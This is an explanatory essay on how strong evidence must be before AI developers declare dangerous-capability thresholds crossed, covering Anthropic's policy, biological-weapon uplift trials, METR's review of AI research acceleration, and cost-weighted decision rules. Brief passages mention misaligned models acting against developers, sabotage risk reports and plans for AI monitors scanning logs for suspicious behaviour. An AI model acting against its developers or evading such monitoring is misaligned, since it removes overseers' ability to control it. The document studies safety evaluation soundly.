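Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4, and wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. In the meantime, automatic filters screened conversations for weapons-related content, which used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, so that someone would have time to notice a thief copying the model's enormous files.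 A company that has been too cautious can relax measures like these fairly quietly, whereas physicists have to retract a mistaken discovery in public, which was one of their reasons for wanting 5 sigma.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for its High biological capability level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind also tries to act early. In 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework used an "alert threshold" on certain early-warning tests, set so that a model would reach it before becoming dangerous.

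### From "not determined" to "acting as though"

Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background. According to an article on the investment site Webull, Anthropic announced in its August 2026 Risk Report that it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold of this kind. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold.

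The August report came fifteen months after the Opus 4 decision. Its new wording probably made little practical difference, because the level 3 protections were already supposed to be running. But according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed at the time, and it revised its earlier assessment of the weapons risk for the worse. A stricter test of the model's biological knowledge would not have found that gap.

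In its August report, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain.

The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic rewrote this definition in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden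 jump in ability before it happened.

An uplift trial seems unlikely to reach 5 sigma on this question. It would need to compare teams that have the model with teams that have the specialist, and Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of such specialists. A trial with 100 of them in one group would require a large share of those in the world.

### A threshold for the pace of research

The other threshold concerns AI that accelerates the development of AI. Anthropic worries about this because faster research could bring all the other dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

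Doubling the pace means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic has to compare the current pace with what it would expect if AI were contributing little to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

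The strength of evidence required varies within this definition. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It need only be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of it. It must also seem "likely" that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. "Plausible" may allow for odds well below even, while "likely" suggests better than even. A single sigma level for the whole threshold would have to replace all three standards.

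The threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so an undetermined result on the pace of research leaves it unmet. This reverses the 2025 rule that applied to Opus 4, under which an undetermined result triggered the safeguards. However, fairly weak evidence about the pace of research can be enough for Anthropic to determine that the threshold has been met.

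After Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the doubling it described could refer either to the pace of progress or to the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October 2026. By that measure, the company had passed a doubling long before then. But a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run, and many of them will fail.

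Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how the two measures are related. Capabilities grow through more computing power and through better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. To double overall progress, she estimates, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' labour, $L$, and on the computing power available for experiments, $C$. If the two matter equally, then

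$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{L\times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10, though she stresses that it is very uncertain. This is close to what the staff reported, so the polls are compatible with a doubled pace of progress. But a company that measured the wrong quantity could be off by a factor of five or six even with no statistical error.

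### From hard to rule out to plausibly crossed

Anthropic's doubts about AI research began under an earlier threshold, in force in early February 2026. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

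Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish an analysis of how a misaligned model might cause harm and what it was doing to prevent that harm. Anthropic had already promised a report on the danger of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. As with Opus 4, Anthropic did some of what crossing the threshold would have required without concluding that the model had crossed it.

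Later that month, Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and to its coarse questions and their framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because there was no public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

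By August, Anthropic's models did so well on its best task-based tests that it could no longer use the scores to distinguish one model from the next, and better tests were harder to find. It had to rely more on indirect signs, such as the trend in benchmark scores and its employees' impressions. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it as a result.

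In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR had access to the private version of the Risk Report. Working from the figures there for one leading indicator, it calculated a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than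 two".

METR did not mean that a crossing was probable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. The outcome therefore depends on the standard of proof. A company that treats a threshold as crossed until it can rule that out would have declared this one crossed, while one that waits until a crossing is more likely than not would have held off, as Anthropic did. If declaring the acceleration present had required 5-sigma evidence, nobody would have thought the question worth raising.

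### What METR found inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a second, broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time employees worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

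Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. In its main analysis, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). That interval accounts for uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to do the analysis. When METR varied its assumptions, including how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted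 the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The choice of assumptions works like a systematic error in physics, and here it creates more uncertainty than chance does. More scores of the same kind would narrow the 95 percent interval but wouldn't show which assumptions were right. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

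METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. Even if that guess is too high, it easily meets the policy's requirement that a substantial contribution be "plausible", but the doubling itself is harder to establish.

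Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Rival physics teams can examine a 5-sigma claim in detail, but if Anthropic announced a 5-sigma acceleration on evidence it couldn't publish, outsiders would have to take the figure on trust.

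### The threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to tell investors about its risks. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it admitted that this had already happened, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research.

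Anthropic filed another amendment on 10 November, having now determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the general pace of its progress, not on its observations of current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The pace of progress can only be measured across a series of models, so no test of Mythos 5.2 alone could have decided the matter.

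Others had read the evidence differently. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its Opus 5.5 system card six weeks earlier.

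The argument for acting on a forecast is that measurements come late. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that produced it and may be using the resulting models to develop the next ones. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had kept METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models.

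The effect of the determination is less clear. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the original version of its policy to pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. For the AI research threshold, it now plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, have other AI systems search those logs for suspicious behaviour, and systematically test whether its models are misaligned. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them on its own. After the November determination, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

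If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold, it takes on one firm obligation. When important parts of the Risk Report covering that model are secret, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion on it. Requiring very strong evidence before declaring the threshold crossed would therefore delay outside review as well as safeguards. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so this requirement may not apply yet.

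Anthropic could also avoid a threshold by changing it, without disputing the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore the event. He also expected developers to act if a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer that they honour their thresholds in every case. In November, Anthropic declared its threshold met when it could still have argued otherwise. But a company that can redefine a capability could get around a 5-sigma rule as easily as a vague one.

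### How large a speed-up would 5 sigma require?

METR's best estimate of the acceleration is about 2, which is the threshold. Under a 5-sigma standard, Anthropic could declare a doubling only if the estimate was at least 5 sigma above 2. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 indicates roughly how large that estimate would have to be.

Speed-ups multiply, so it makes sense to measure the distance on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. METR's range is almost symmetrical on this scale, because 2 is about 1.5 times 1.3, and 3 is 1.5 times 2. If the range covers 90 percent of METR's uncertainty, it extends 1.645 sigma on each side, so

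$$\sigma=\frac{\ln 3-\ln 1.3}{2\times 1.645}\approx 0.254$$

An estimate 5 sigma above 2 would be

$$2\times e^{5\times 0.254}\approx 7.1$$

If the range covers 95 percent, the 1.645 becomes 1.96, sigma falls to about 0.213, and the answer is 5.8. The table also gives results for lower bars.

| Bar for declaring that the pace has doubled | Estimate needed if METR's range covers 90 percent | Estimate needed if it covers 95 percent |
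|---|---|---|
| 1.6 sigma | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 sigma | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 sigma | 7.1 | 5.8 |

It is unclear which column to use. Mowshowitz calls the range a confidence interval, but METR said only that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, which could easily mean something looser. If it is an 80 percent interval, the 5-sigma figure rises to about 10. The 95 percent level that Bot Mutiny reports belongs to the narrower benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using that interval alone would lower the 5-sigma figure to 4.4, but would ignore the uncertainty about METR's assumptions.

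With this much uncertainty, Anthropic would declare a doubling only when its models seemed to be improving about six or seven times as fast as before. If they seemed to be improving four or five times as fast, it could still call the result undetermined.

Better measurements would lower that figure, but they would have to be far more precise. To recognise a true speed-up of 2.5 as more than a doubling at 5 sigma, METR would need a 95 percent interval of about 2.3 to 2.7, which is roughly a fifth as wide as its present range on a logarithmic scale. If all the uncertainty came from chance, that would take about 23 times as much data. Anthropic does not produce nearly enough models to supply it, and more data would not settle the disagreements over method.

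A 5-sigma standard for ruling out the acceleration would be just as hard to meet. The estimate would have to fall to between 0.6 and 0.7, meaning that progress had slowed by about a third or more. Even the claim that Anthropic has sped up at all is only about 3 sigma on METR's range, which physicists would call evidence and not a discovery. The 1.97 that METR calculated for the summer is less than a tenth of a sigma below the policy's threshold of 2, so nobody could tell from such data whether the company had crossed it.

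These calculations also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they assume that METR's uncertainty follows a bell curve as far out as 5 sigma. METR based its range on its judgment of a modest number of models, about fifteen interviews and internal records. Such judgment may distinguish a likely speed-up from an unlikely one, but nobody has the track record to show that it is wrong only once in 3.5 million times. The same is true of the forecasts that Anthropic relied on in November. A rule requiring 5 sigma from observed data would have excluded those forecasts, and Anthropic would have had to wait for the acceleration to appear in scores from models it had already built.

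## How often would a 5-sigma bar miss a real capability?

How often a 5-sigma bar would miss a real capability in a test for help with biological weapons depends largely on how many volunteers the developer recruits. A developer can add volunteers to such a test, but Anthropic can't produce dozens of extra generations of models to measure its pace of research more precisely.

Suppose the task is harder than in the trial imagined earlier, and 10 percent of novices succeed without the model and 25 percent with it. These rates are realistic, since forecasters expected 12 and 27 percent in the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The null hypothesis is again that the model gives no help.

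### How many people the trial needs

The number of people required in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[\,p_c(1-p_c)+p_m(1-p_m)\,\big]}{(p_m-p_c-d)^2}$$

As before, $p_c$ and $p_m$ are the success rates without and with the model, and $d$ is the difference under the null hypothesis, which is zero here. The bar, in sigmas, is $z_\alpha$. The term $z_\beta$ allows for results that fall below the expected one by chance. Without this term, the expected result would lie exactly on the bar, and the trial would detect the effect only half the time. For 80 percent power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

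The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two groups, which is 0.09 + 0.1875 = 0.2775. The denominator is the square of the difference between the groups, or 0.15² = 0.0225. Because of the square, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many people. Dividing 0.2775 by 0.0225 gives 12.33, so

$$\text{5 percent test: } n=(1.645+0.842)^2\times 12.33\approx 77$$

$$\text{5-sigma test: } n=(5+0.842)^2\times 12.33\approx 421$$

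The 5-sigma trial needs 842 people in total, about 5.5 times the 154 needed with the lower bar, to have the same one-in-five chance of missing the capability.

Both trials test only whether the model helps at all. If the developer wants to show that the model more than doubles the novices' success rate, $d$ becomes 0.10, and the gap to detect shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. The 5 percent test then needs 687 people in each group, and the 5-sigma test needs 3,788.

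### The same trial under a higher bar

A developer might adopt the 5-sigma bar without enlarging its trial. With 77 people in each group, the usual size of chance variation in the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2775}{77}}\approx 0.060$$

The real difference of 0.15 is 2.5 standard errors, so an average trial would produce a 2.5-sigma result. A trial would pass a 5-sigma bar only if chance raised its result by at least another 2.5 sigma, which has a probability of about 0.6 percent. Passing a 3-sigma bar would take only another half sigma, which has a probability of 31 percent.

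| Bar | People needed in each group for 80 percent power | Chance of detecting the effect with 77 in each group | Success rate with the model that 77 in each group would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (1.6 sigma) | 77 | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 sigma | 183 | 31 percent | 35 percent |
| 5 sigma | 421 | 0.6 percent | 49 percent |

With the smaller trial, the 5-sigma bar would miss this capability more than 99 percent of the time. The last column shows how much more dangerous a model would have to be for the same trial to probably detect it. At 5 sigma, the model would have to raise the success rate almost fivefold, from 10 to 49 percent.

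### The trials that developers have run

Few developers have run even small trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

The trial of Claude Opus 4 was part of the evidence behind the undetermined verdict of May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported an average score of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every plan contained critical failures.

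Anthropic gives the ± figures without explaining them. If they are the standard deviations of individual scores, and each group had nine people, the difference is

$$\frac{0.63-0.25}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.13^2}{9}+\dfrac{0.13^2}{9}}}\approx 6.2\text{ sigma}$$

But nine people give only a rough idea of how widely scores vary. The standard correction, which uses Student's t-distribution instead of a bell curve, lowers the result to about 4.4 sigma. If the ± figures are instead 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages, the result is about 3.7 sigma. If they are standard errors, it is only about 2 sigma, but then most of the control group would have had to score close to either 0 or 100 percent, which is hard to believe.

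So the trial came fairly close to showing at 5 sigma that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, with only about 18 people, because the effect was so large. But it gave hardly any evidence on the question Anthropic had to answer, which was whether Opus 4 helped them too much. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the measured uplift of 2.53 times is only about half a sigma below that limit.

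Groups this small can also make 5 sigma unreachable if the developer ranks all the plans from best to worst instead of assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the model makes no difference, every way of dividing the ranks between the groups is equally likely. With 12 people in each group, there are about 2.7 million ways. Even if everyone with the model beat everyone without it, the p-value would be one in 2.7 million, just short of 5 sigma. A trial with equal groups needs at least 13 people in each for this test to reach 5 sigma.

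Anthropic's later trials were no larger. A trial of Claude Opus 4.5 compared ten people with eleven. In a more recent one, reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group, averaging 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. But a rank test comparing six people with twelve can't exceed 3.9 sigma, even if all twelve outperform all six.

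In June 2026, the strongest sign that Claude Mythos 5 might be approaching the threshold for novel weapons came from an exercise with six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models. The pairs had to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic reported that two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. With three pairs of each kind, even the most lopsided ranking would occur by chance once in 20 tries. A 5-sigma rule would therefore give no weight to the most informative single test Anthropic had on that threshold.

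Trials in real laboratories have mostly been tiny too. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person pilot from 2024 that found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another small pilot, with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Apart from their own trial, Hong and colleagues found only studies that were short or had at most ten participants.

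A modest trial can still reach 5 sigma if the effect is large and each person supplies a lot of data. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems at a computer. Ten of them worked through many problems over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47 typically did one coding task each. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 5.8 sigma above no effect and 3 sigma above a doubling of accuracy. But answering questions at a computer is much easier to arrange and repeat than growing cells in a laboratory.

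### Models change faster than trials finish

The 153-person laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out in that time. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and expects future trials to be quicker to prepare.

At the same rate, the same laboratory would need about 44 weeks to run the experiment alone with 842 people. A trial of Claude Mythos 5 that began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic published the model's test results, would finish in April 2027. During that time, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 arrived in November. Several laboratories working in parallel could shorten the trial, but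 each would need its own trained staff and equipment.

Physicists searching for the Higgs boson could add their 2012 data to their 2011 data because the particle had not changed. A developer that pools results from several models measures their average, which may hide the danger of the newest one. Results also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. By 2026, newer models gave more accurate advice on the same tasks.

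The delay is likely to be longest for models near the threshold, where it matters most. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. One reason is that, when the developer tests against the threshold itself, the denominator in the sample-size formula shrinks towards zero as the model's true effect gets closer to the threshold, so the number of people required grows without limit.

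Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer an early mathematical treatment of late detection. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and ask how far AI systems will pass a threshold before tests reveal it. In the simplest case, where tests are equally sensitive all along the scale,

$$P(\text{crossing detected})=1-e^{-r(y-y^*)}$$

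Here $y$ is the system's true level of danger, $y^*$ is the threshold, and $r$ is the sensitivity of the tests. On average, a system whose capabilities keep rising passes the threshold by $1/r$ before the tests detect it. A stricter standard of proof lowers $r$, and halving $r$ doubles the average overshoot. The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of $r$, which Bova and colleagues admit is hard to obtain.

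To address the timing problem, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and relying on quicker tests in between. It accepts that a model might be available for a few months before a trial shows that its safeguards are too weak. METR argues that this delay is tolerable only if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

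Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit. This plan would let a developer act before a large trial had finished, whereas a rule requiring 5-sigma evidence from people using the new model would not.

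### Where 5 sigma is cheap

These delays arise because the trials need people. In an automated cyber test, a model tries to break into a practice computer system, and a program checks whether it has succeeded. Suppose an old model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and a new one in 25 percent. Testers again need 421 attempts by each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at 5 sigma. If each attempt takes two hours and testers run 100 at a time, they can finish all 842 in about 18 hours. Applying the 5-sigma standard to a test like this uses some computing power and delays the result by less than a day.

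Developers don't always use this advantage. In an automated test of RNA design reported in April 2026, Anthropic gave each model only eight attempts, with up to two hours for each.

Repeating a test is easy, but it doesn't remove all the uncertainty. If a model attacks the same practice system 421 times, testers learn very precisely how often it can break into that system. To learn how well it attacks computer systems in general, they need many different targets, which someone has to build. With 20 targets, a few unusually easy ones could raise a model's average score, and more attempts at the same 20 would not correct it.

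## How should the costs of false alarms and misses set the bar?

In the trial with 77 people in each group, a 5-sigma bar would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would nearly always miss the dangerous model. Whether a developer should accept that trade-off depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm brings unnecessary safeguards and delays, and some people go without a useful model. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, which may lead to a disaster or to no harm at all. The harm from a miss should therefore be counted as the average extra harm across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

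### The cheapest decision on average

Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, once the developer has seen the data. If the developer declares the capability present, it is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If it doesn't, its expected cost is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}=\frac{1}{1+L}$$

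where $L$ is the loss ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the two errors cost the same, the developer should declare the capability when it is more likely than not. If a miss costs 100 times as much, it should declare at any probability above 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

As with a new particle, the odds after a test equal the prior odds, $O_0$, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, $\Lambda$. The same rule can therefore be written in terms of the evidence. The developer should declare the capability present when

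$$\Lambda>\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Weaker evidence is enough to conclude that the system has the capability when a miss would be worse or the capability was more likely to begin with. The rule doesn't set a fixed number of sigmas, so to find one the developer has to work out how strongly each possible test result would support that conclusion.

### What the rule recommends for one trial

In the same trial, a useless model would produce results centred on 0 sigma, and one that raised the success rate from 10 to 25 percent would produce results centred on 2.5 sigma. If both sets of results follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for a result of $z$ sigma is

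$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{e^{-(z-2.5)^2/2}}{e^{-z^2/2}}=e^{2.5z-3.125}$$

A result of 1.25 sigma, halfway between the two centres, is equally probable under both hypotheses. Setting $\Lambda(z)$ equal to $1/(L\,O_0)$ gives the best cut-off:

$$z^*=1.25-\frac{\ln(L\,O_0)}{2.5}$$

In this trial, the likelihood ratio at 5 sigma is about 11,800. If the capability was as likely as not before the trial, 5 sigma is therefore the best cut-off only if a false alarm, which leads to needless safeguards, is about 11,800 times as bad as a miss, which leaves a dangerous model without them.

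If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the odds that the model is dangerous are even before the test, the developer should presume danger unless the data clearly point the other way. The best cut-off is then about −0.6 sigma, so the developer would declare the capability present even if two fewer people succeeded with the model than without it. A result of −0.6 sigma is 100 times as likely if the model is useless as if it is dangerous. That leaves about a 1 percent chance that it is dangerous, which is just enough to justify the safeguards.

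Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the costs stay the same. The best cut-off rises to about 2.2 sigma, so about ten more people must succeed with the model than without it. The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is 10, which again brings the probability of danger to about 1 percent. When a capability is unlikely beforehand, the test result must favor danger to justify an alarm, but it can still fall far short of 5 sigma.

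The table compares the total cost of several rules across 1,000 models, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100.

| Rule | Harmless models declared dangerous | Dangerous models missed | Total cost at even prior odds | Total cost at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declare | 100 percent | None | 500 | 999 |
| Declare above −0.6 sigma | 72 percent | 0.1 percent | 410 | 722 |
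| Declare above 1.6 sigma | 5 percent | 20 percent | 9,800 | 70 |
| Declare above 2.2 sigma | 1.5 percent | 37 percent | 18,600 | 52 |
| Declare above 5 sigma | Almost none | 99.4 percent | 49,700 | 99 |
| Never declare | None | 100 percent | 50,000 | 100 |

In both cost columns, the 5-sigma rule does barely better than never declaring anything, so a developer that planned to use it could save the expense of the trial. At even odds, the best rule also improves little on deciding without a trial, since it costs 410 and always declaring costs 500. At those odds and costs, a trial this small can rarely change a sensible developer's decision.

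A larger trial can make both errors rare. With 421 people in each group, the same dangerous model would produce results centred on 5.8 sigma. At even odds, the best cut-off rises to 2.1 sigma, still well below 5 sigma, and the total cost falls from 410 to about 13. Lyons saw no obvious way to make physicists' required significance rise with the amount of data, but the expected-cost rule does this automatically.

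By the same arithmetic, 5 sigma is easier to justify in particle physics. If a proposed particle has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and a search has the same sensitivity as the smaller trial, 5 sigma is the best cut-off when a false discovery is about 12 times as bad as a missed one. That ratio is plausible, given the wasted work and embarrassment that follow a false discovery.

All these figures assume that the model either gives no help or raises the success rate to exactly 25 percent. A fuller calculation would assign a probability and a cost to every amount of help in between.

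### Should scientists weigh the costs at all?

Statisticians have linked the standard of proof to the consequences of error since the early days of modern testing theory. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, recalled an old question about how many judges should have to agree before a court convicts someone. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, the danger from released criminals, and current ethical views. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but how to balance them "must be left to the investigator".

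Neyman and Pearson also noted that it is very easy to make false alarms as rare as one likes. A developer can do it by raising the bar. It is harder to do this without missing real effects, so they based the decision on the likelihood ratio. For any given rate of false alarms, a test based on this ratio misses as few real effects as possible. They left prior odds largely to a separate paper, *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*.

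Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, extended the point to science in general. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin should require more evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves this.

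Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, is among those who have used the concept to argue that values have a legitimate place in scientific reasoning.

The classic reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let others judge how bad each kind of error is. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because people use the same hypothesis for different purposes and no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. On this view, an outside evaluator might report a 5 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a company and a regulator could both accept that estimate but make different decisions. A company that thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm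 would not declare the threshold crossed, because its cut-off is 9 percent. A regulator that thinks a miss is 100 times as bad would declare it crossed.

Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that reporting a probability of 5 percent already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 5 percent. This answer is weak because the evaluator can give a range and explain what would change it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics' attack on Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, because they must communicate their results in a usable form and may not get to choose that form. An evaluator who has to answer "ruled out" or "not ruled out" can't convert a 5 percent probability into either answer without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

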